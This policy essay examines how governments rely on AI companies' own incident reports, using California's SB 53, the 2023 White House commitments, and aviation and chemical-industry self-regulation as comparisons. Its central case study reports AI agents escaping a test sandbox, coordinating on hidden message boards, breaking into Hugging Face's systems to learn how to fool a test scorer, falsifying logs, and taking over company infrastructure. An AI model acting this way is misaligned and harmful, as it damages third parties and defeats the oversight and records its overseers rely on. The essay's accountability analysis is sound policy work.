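# When AI companies report their own harms: accountability gaps and how governments can find out independently

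## How governments came to rely on AI companies' own reports

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models, run them for customers, and keep the records of what the models do. If a model causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, the company that built it is often the first to know, and sometimes nobody else finds out. Regulators call such an event an incident, though each law defines which incidents must be reported. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and that policymakers and the public do not have access to it. Authorities therefore depend heavily on self-reports, which are the responsible company's own accounts of a harm or failure, given to an authority or to the public.

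Whether a company has to give such an account depends on where it operates and what went wrong. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reviewed American law for Reuters in September 2026 and found no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws do require disclosure in some cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a company that sees something alarming in its own testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if no data has leaked and no customer has been hurt. Lawmakers in Washington have debated stronger rules since July 2026, when OpenAI said its AI agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised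 the systems of the startup Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act and a few newer state laws already require more disclosure.

### Four jobs, and who does them

Keeping AI models safe involves at least four jobs, and a government can leave any of them to the company. The first is setting the safety standard, such as how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before its developer must hold it back. The second is testing models against that standard, usually by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The third is detecting failures that the tests miss, whether among customers or inside the company, where staff may use a model that the public never sees. The fourth is reporting those failures to people who can act on them.

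A government can write the standard and leave the testing to the company, or let the company write its own standard and then send inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) made a similar point in *Responsive Regulation*, a book on mixing public and private regulation. They argued that a state can hand rule-making, monitoring or punishment to a firm without handing over the other two. These functions still depend on one another, however. A company that monitors its models badly may report very few failures even if it acts in good faith and reports every one it finds.

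Self-regulation is the broadest term for any arrangement in which companies set, check or enforce the safety rules that apply to them. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, uses the term for everything from purely private arrangements to delegated rules that the state enforces. The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are near the private end of this range, because the companies agreed to test their own models and publish the results but faced no penalty for failing to do so.

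Delegated oversight is a narrower arrangement in which a public authority is responsible for checking something but leaves the checking to the company, or to someone the company chooses. California does this in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The law requires the largest of them to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

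Under mandatory self-reporting, the company still detects and describes its own failures, but it cannot choose whether to disclose them. Under the same California law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

In 1982, the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a more specific design called enforced self-regulation, which he developed with the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres. The government compels each firm to write safety rules that fit its own business. Outside groups may comment on the draft, and an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too lax. Legislation sets a minimum standard. The firm then sets up its own inspection group, and government inspectors mainly audit that group's independence and toughness. If management overrules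 the group, the firm's compliance director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Ayres and Braithwaite call the arrangement "enforced" because the state both requires the firm to regulate itself and can punish breaches of the firm's own rules.

SB 53 resembles this design in one respect, which is that the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law does not specify which standards or methods the framework should contain. No agency has to approve the framework either. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that a company could lawfully declare that it does almost nothing about these risks, and could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new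 version. Ayres and Braithwaite's model includes an approval step to prevent this.

### What accountability requires

None of these terms determines whether a company is accountable. The most useful definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. His article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, but its terms also apply well to companies. It treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

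By this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not be fines, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Bovens uses the possibility of consequences to distinguish being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information".

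Suppose that a model in internal use gets around its developer's monitoring, and the developer tells a state agency that a brief fault occurred and that staff fixed it within the hour. Officials can ask how long the fault really lasted, but the answer will come from the same staff and logs as the report, and they have nothing to check it against. Their judgment then rests on the company's version of events, even though the case seems to meet every part of the definition of accountability: the company had to explain itself, officials may ask questions, and a fine is possible. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" in the meaning of accountability. A forum can do little of either when its only source has an interest in the outcome.

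If a company files no report, the process never begins. This is the clearest kind of accountability gap, a point at which nobody outside the company can learn what happened, question it or impose a consequence. A misleading report at least leaves a document that a former employee or victim may later contradict.

### From voluntary promises to "trust but verify"

For decades, the American government let technology companies largely police themselves because it feared stifling a lucrative industry. It became less willing to do so with social media after scandals at Facebook, first over its handling of user data and then over child safety. The government nonetheless started with the same approach to AI, as Miller (2024) describes in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*

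In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the companies promised to red-team their models with both internal and outside testers, to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to publish a report on every significant new public release. The document sets no deadline for reporting problems, does not define an incident and names no agency to receive reports. The promise to publish did not cover models that a company kept for its own use. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called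 them "only a first step".

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every signatory had joined some forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for giving the government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The scores measure published evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. That uncertainty remains because the White House had created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

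Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish test results with major new systems. Former insiders gave the Senate a different account in September 2024. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Miller asked the original seven signatories what they had done to meet the commitments and found that none of their answers used the word "audit".

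The first American law written specifically for frontier developers came from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that critics had attacked for creating new liability for harms caused by AI, and asked three prominent academics and policy experts for advice on an alternative. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify", in which policymakers respect what developers know about their own technology but make sure that somebody independent can validate their claims. The report argued partly from the history of oil companies, which did not fully share their climate change research with policymakers or the public. Independent risk assessment, it argued, could have given decision-makers better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to attribute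 the same motives to AI companies, but they concluded that transparency is often insufficient without some means of verification.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and a California State Senate press release presented it as enacting the working group's recommendations. The Legislature justified moving beyond voluntary reporting in the text of *California SB 53* (2025), finding that not all developers were providing reporting "that is consistent and sufficient" and that the government needed mandatory, standardized reports.

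California's SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. An earlier draft would have required outside audits of some AI systems, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, is more favorable. It describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, and notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Yet it too calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both sources call the law a first step, but Americans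 for Responsible Innovation objects to adopting it as the federal standard, while Ziosi and colleagues expect California's experience with it to provide evidence for federal policy.

### The case for relying on companies

The oldest serious argument for relying on companies is that the state cannot do the work alone. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, reported that the American securities dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association in 1969. At an Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, the parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors also knew where to look. For example, a medical director who suspected a scientist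 of inventing test results could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the laboratory had used.

Each part of this argument is stronger for AI. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and there seem to be few specialists outside them. Of the people who worked on the 2026 Carnegie report, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Companies also hold the logs, which matter because a model's most serious risks often appear only after release, when people use it in ways no tester anticipated. To see the same information, a regulator would need standing access to ordinary users' private conversations, which would create other problems.

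Developers can also act faster than governments. A developer that notices a fault can restrict or withdraw a model before an agency learns that anything is wrong. It can revise its own rules as its technology changes, whereas legislation takes years and may describe outdated models by the time it takes effect. This flexibility is a considerable advantage, but it also lets a company loosen its rules.

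Being able to find failures does not give a company a reason to disclose them. Braithwaite, who argued for company inspectors, observed that firms may be more capable than government but are "not necessarily more willing". In his account, a voluntary program will stop violations that cost the firm money, many that make no financial difference, and even some profitable ones if management wants employees to take compliance seriously. Firms commonly ignore recommendations that cost more than that. Reporting an AI incident can easily fall into this last group, since the report may bring bad publicity, lawsuits or a delayed product, and the benefit goes mostly to other people.

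### From event to consequence

Before a government can act on a failure, someone has to detect it, classify it by deciding whether it meets the legal test for a reportable incident, and report it to an authority. Officials then check the report against whatever else they know, investigate if questions remain, and either impose consequences or decide that none are due.

When only the company is watching, it alone detects, classifies and reports incidents. The authority receives no report if the company's monitoring system misses an incident, a lawyer reads the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, or an executive decides to keep quiet. The state is responsible for checking, investigating and imposing consequences, but officials can start only once they learn of the incident from a company report or another source.

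## One case from start to finish: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a long task with software tools and little supervision. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. To measure the full extent of the models' abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI's technical report attributed most of the activity to a research model that only a small number of its employees used, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

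OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have each published a detailed account, so for part of the period anyone can compare OpenAI's self-report with other evidence.

### Who knew what, and when

Almost two months passed between the first known sighting inside OpenAI and the company's public disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange unauthorized messages and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI, which saw some of this |
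| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run, and staff let the run continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity brings down an internal server | OpenAI's security leaders, who were unaware of the agents' message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cut off the intruder without knowing who it was |
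| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Law enforcement and the public, but nobody had named the source |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to evidence of its agents' role | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

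People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before the attack, but the information did not reach those who needed it. In late May, a team saw an agent use a makeshift message board where agents from separate runs left notes for one another. Responders investigating the June 27 alert also recognized a message board and traced it to an ExploitGym run. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the failed server. They shut it down, tightened access and told the software's maker, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

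Any reporting duty would have been hard to apply at this stage, because several employees knew facts that an official would have wanted, but the people who would have decided whether to file a report didn't know them.

Hugging Face learned of the attack from its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted software flagged the intrusion, and that the company used another AI model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, and both guesses were wrong.

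OpenAI had the opposite problem. It held the records of the attack but did not know there was a victim. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, where the agents had gone on to seize control of a research cluster. While following up on the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. Citing Reuters, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

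### How the public account changed

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". It credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered anomalous activity internally. The statement did not mention the sightings in May and June or the security incident of July 5.

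OpenAI soon came under pressure to disclose more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who had warned the Senate about internal guardrails in 2024. Toner wanted the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

On July 28 OpenAI corrected the description of the main model, calling it an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff revealed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and had also compromised OpenAI's own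 infrastructure. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, which included the June 27 alert and the late-May sighting.

An official who relied on OpenAI's July 21 statement would not have known about the earlier warnings, which bear directly on whether the company had been careless. The gradual disclosure does not prove concealment, since OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and was still investigating.

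It is harder to establish what OpenAI told governments, and when. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's SB 53 did not require a report, because it covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of test. The European Union's AI Act requires more, and OpenAI appears to have dealt with EU authorities more fully than with American legislators. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, asked in September whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory requirements.

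American state officials mostly had to ask for information after the fact. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI and the outside researchers both describe an internal test. Alabama went further and announced a subpoena on August 24, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

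### The terms for outside investigators

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two employees of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms of access in detail.

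The team spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. The team could request data and question staff, but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The team stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

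The two sides settled on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, and whether they tried to hide it. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behavior. The two sides ruled out the questions that a regulator would probably ask first: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the compromise extended, and how well the company had investigated and responded. They also left out whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training.

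The team did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents. It could not test, for example, OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was supporting OpenAI's outside lawyers.

### What the outsiders added, and what they could not settle

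OpenAI's first statement named the types of model involved but not the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive, which was that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test. The transcripts indicated that the agents could already produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

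The team might have missed much of this on its original schedule. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. More than twice as many agents turned out to have joined the attack. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search.

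Some of the evidence was unreliable. The agents had falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the team examined. All the examples the team found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. But more thorough tampering would have been harder to detect, and the team could not rule it out. This is a problem for any system of self-reporting, because a company could file an honest report based on records that its own agents had altered.

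The volume of material also weakened the investigation. Three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it.

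The researchers also do not know why a large share of the agents, including every central attack coordinator they had identified, stopped at about the same moment around the start of July 12. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure between July 13 and July 19, but those days fell outside the agreed period. Nobody has fully explained why the sighting in late May went no further inside OpenAI, and in August the company was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

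Wijk and colleagues nonetheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. OpenAI had let them in while its own inquiry was under way and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. Cotra, in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, described the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, early access is very valuable. But the researchers, while standing by their conclusions, acknowledged that a report of this kind might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

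Critics focused on what OpenAI withheld. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's and noted that it omitted the exact prompt given to the agents. The METR team supplied some of the missing detail, finding that the agents were told to use only one specified security flaw and warned that other approaches would fail the test. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* complained more broadly that OpenAI published general categories of risk but withheld specific events.

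The investigators have the stronger argument about what access can achieve, because without it nobody outside OpenAI would have known how many agents took part or what they were trying to do. But the arrangement was weak oversight, because OpenAI was free to refuse it and the agreed questions excluded the company's own conduct.

### Similar cases at other companies and on a German website

When OpenAI made its disclosure, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed no similar events, but that such events might still have occurred. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

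Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after the OpenAI incident became public, according to TNW. This suggests that a company's records can contain evidence of an incident that nobody has recognized. Meta also disclosed its own case, though it is unclear who noticed it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) grouped both companies' disclosures with those of OpenAI and British government researchers, as cases in which models taking cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat by breaking into other organizations' networks.

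Outsiders discovered the next OpenAI case without the company's help. Reuters reported on September 4 that AI agents had taken over parts of DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the activity, which dated from May, in late August while searching the public internet for unauthorized agent behavior. They counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) put the total at 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names over six weeks.

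The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they had to infer who was responsible. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, and much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Neither fact is conclusive. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. This defense did not depend on mistaken identity. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* also reported the company's denial that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

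According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had learned of the German activity weeks before the story appeared. OpenAI may be right that the activity did not belong in a report on Hugging Face, but the company had not disclosed it anywhere else. What everyone else could learn therefore depended on how OpenAI decided what belonged to each incident.

Hugging Face's software flagged the July attack and an automated alert started OpenAI's investigation, so TNW went too far in concluding from these cases that automated monitoring had never caught an agent breakout. On DseWiki, moderators were already removing posts while the agents were active, so the people running the site were probably the first to notice that something was wrong. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected sites, said OpenAI had not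 contacted him. He would not say whether he had contacted the authorities.

### Where public authorities depended on OpenAI

Officials learned of the attack on Hugging Face without any help from OpenAI. That was partly luck, because the agents had attacked a technology company with good monitoring of its own. When the agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure the following week, there was no outside victim, so only OpenAI could report it.

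Even in the Hugging Face case, law enforcement had a report of a crime but no suspect. OpenAI supplied the name on July 20 and 21, after an alert about something else. Without that alert, or if OpenAI had been less forthcoming, investigators would have had to work from the traces left at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also decided which events counted as incidents. Its staff judged that the run behind the June 27 alert could continue, and the company later chose not to publicize the German activity. It has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. According to TNW, the proposal would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the messages on a public wiki.

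Officials could check OpenAI's account of July 11 to 13 against Hugging Face's evidence. For the warnings in May and June, they had only OpenAI's records and its staff's memories. The METR team could not help with those warnings because its agreed period began on June 26 and its questions did not cover the company's response.

State attorneys general can compel answers, and TNW reported that 15 of them ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence, including notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. But OpenAI holds most of what they need, including the model that led the attack. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta said the office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta had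 helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 through a binding agreement that requires the company to keep an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. That agreement binds only OpenAI, so if another developer's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Bonta would probably have had to rely on California's general laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

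## What happened when other industries checked themselves

In several dangerous industries, American companies have done part of the checking that a regulator would otherwise do, in some cases for decades. Aircraft makers approve parts of their own designs on the government's behalf, and nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct and graded their own compliance with it, and the oil industry wrote many of the offshore standards that its regulator enforced. These arrangements have lasted long enough for outsiders to see where they failed, though AI companies may behave differently.

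### Aviation: Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design before anyone can sell it. The agency has never had enough engineers to examine everything, and for more than 50 years it has let qualified people at the manufacturers do some of the work. Since 2005 it has done this through the Organization Designation Authorization program. At Boeing, a unit of employees checks the company's designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays and supervises them. The FAA meant the program to cover familiar, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could concentrate on new and safety-critical ones.

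The FAA also delegated much of the safety-critical certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the agency. The tasks that the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software.

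MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives had known about several of the problems. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of these representatives knew of the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016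 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the problems that later brought down both planes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which the warning for disagreeing sensors did not work, and also did not tell the agency.

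Some of this silence was within the rules. The representatives' job was to decide whether a design complied with particular requirements, and in several cases they weren't required to pass on other bad news. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also made it hard for them to contact the FAA directly about anything except technical questions.

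The FAA knew of this conflict of interest before it approved the plane. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing. The investigations had found, among other things, that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits were then more than $10 billion a year.

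The FAA had the legal power to look at almost anything, but it often did not know what to ask for. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to move the plane's tail more forcefully at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already found that the FAA's checks on companies like Boeing often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. In February 2017 the FAA employees' unions warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

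Democratic staff wrote the House report and studied only Boeing's unit. Manufacturers had similar authority between 2010 and 2018, when American airlines had only one passenger death. An expert committee the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes defended the certification system and recommended keeping delegation. The 737 MAX is therefore weak evidence against delegation in general, but much stronger evidence against delegating certification of a new and dangerous system to employees who have no clear duty to report their concerns.

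Congress was still considering reform when the House report came out in September 2020 (Shepardson, 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). That December it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each person who acts on its behalf. Those people can speak to the agency directly, and managers are barred from interfering with them. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

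The FAA also took back a separate job, inspecting each finished plane and certifying it as airworthy. It stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After a panel flew off a 737 MAX in midair in January 2024, the agency capped production of the model at 38 planes a month, and it had raised the cap to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

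The FAA then tested whether it could trust Boeing again. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and government inspectors issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) described as limited delegation. The FAA (2026) announced that both sides had produced comparable findings over about eight months, and that Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes on July 20, 2026. Boeing knew that the agency was comparing results, so it may have been more careful than usual. Still, the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own, whereas no authority had its own findings to compare when OpenAI described the warnings it received in May and June 2026.

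The FAA seems to have kept more of the work on new designs for itself. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other novel or safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

### Chemicals: a code of conduct without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the American public blamed chemical companies as a group. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash compared environmental codes like this one across American trade associations and found that they had emerged only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

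Responsible Care was self-regulation, and the government did not formally delegate anything to it. Members agreed to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programs but let them choose their own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less office paper. Every year each company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside the company had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

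The Environmental Protection Agency had a separate source of information because a federal law required most sizable plants to report their annual releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not the owner belonged to the association. Two business school researchers, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used those reports to find out whether the program worked. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987, before the program began, to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

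King and Lenox adjusted each plant's emissions for toxicity and plant size, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and large plants naturally release more. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, so one pound of a highly toxic chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They added up the results for 246 chemicals and then estimated how much a plant of the same size, in the same part of the industry, would normally release that year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the company's score changed from year to year.

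There were reasons to expect the program to work without penalties. Executives might shame laggards at meetings, companies might absorb new values, and leading firms might teach others how to cut pollution cheaply. But *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) later described the main dangers in economic terms: poor performers could join for the good name, members could do less once they had it, and companies could benefit from a reputation that others had worked to improve.

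Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, which limited what this test could detect. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the program had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

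The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The pace increased after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. The extra progress came from companies outside the program, perhaps because membership protected companies from criticism and turned attention to nonmembers.

The study measured only routine toxic emissions, so it could not show whether members had fewer accidents or treated workers better, and its models explained only a small part of the variation between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is still unusually good evidence about self-regulation, because few programs offer a large comparison group and measurements from before the program started.

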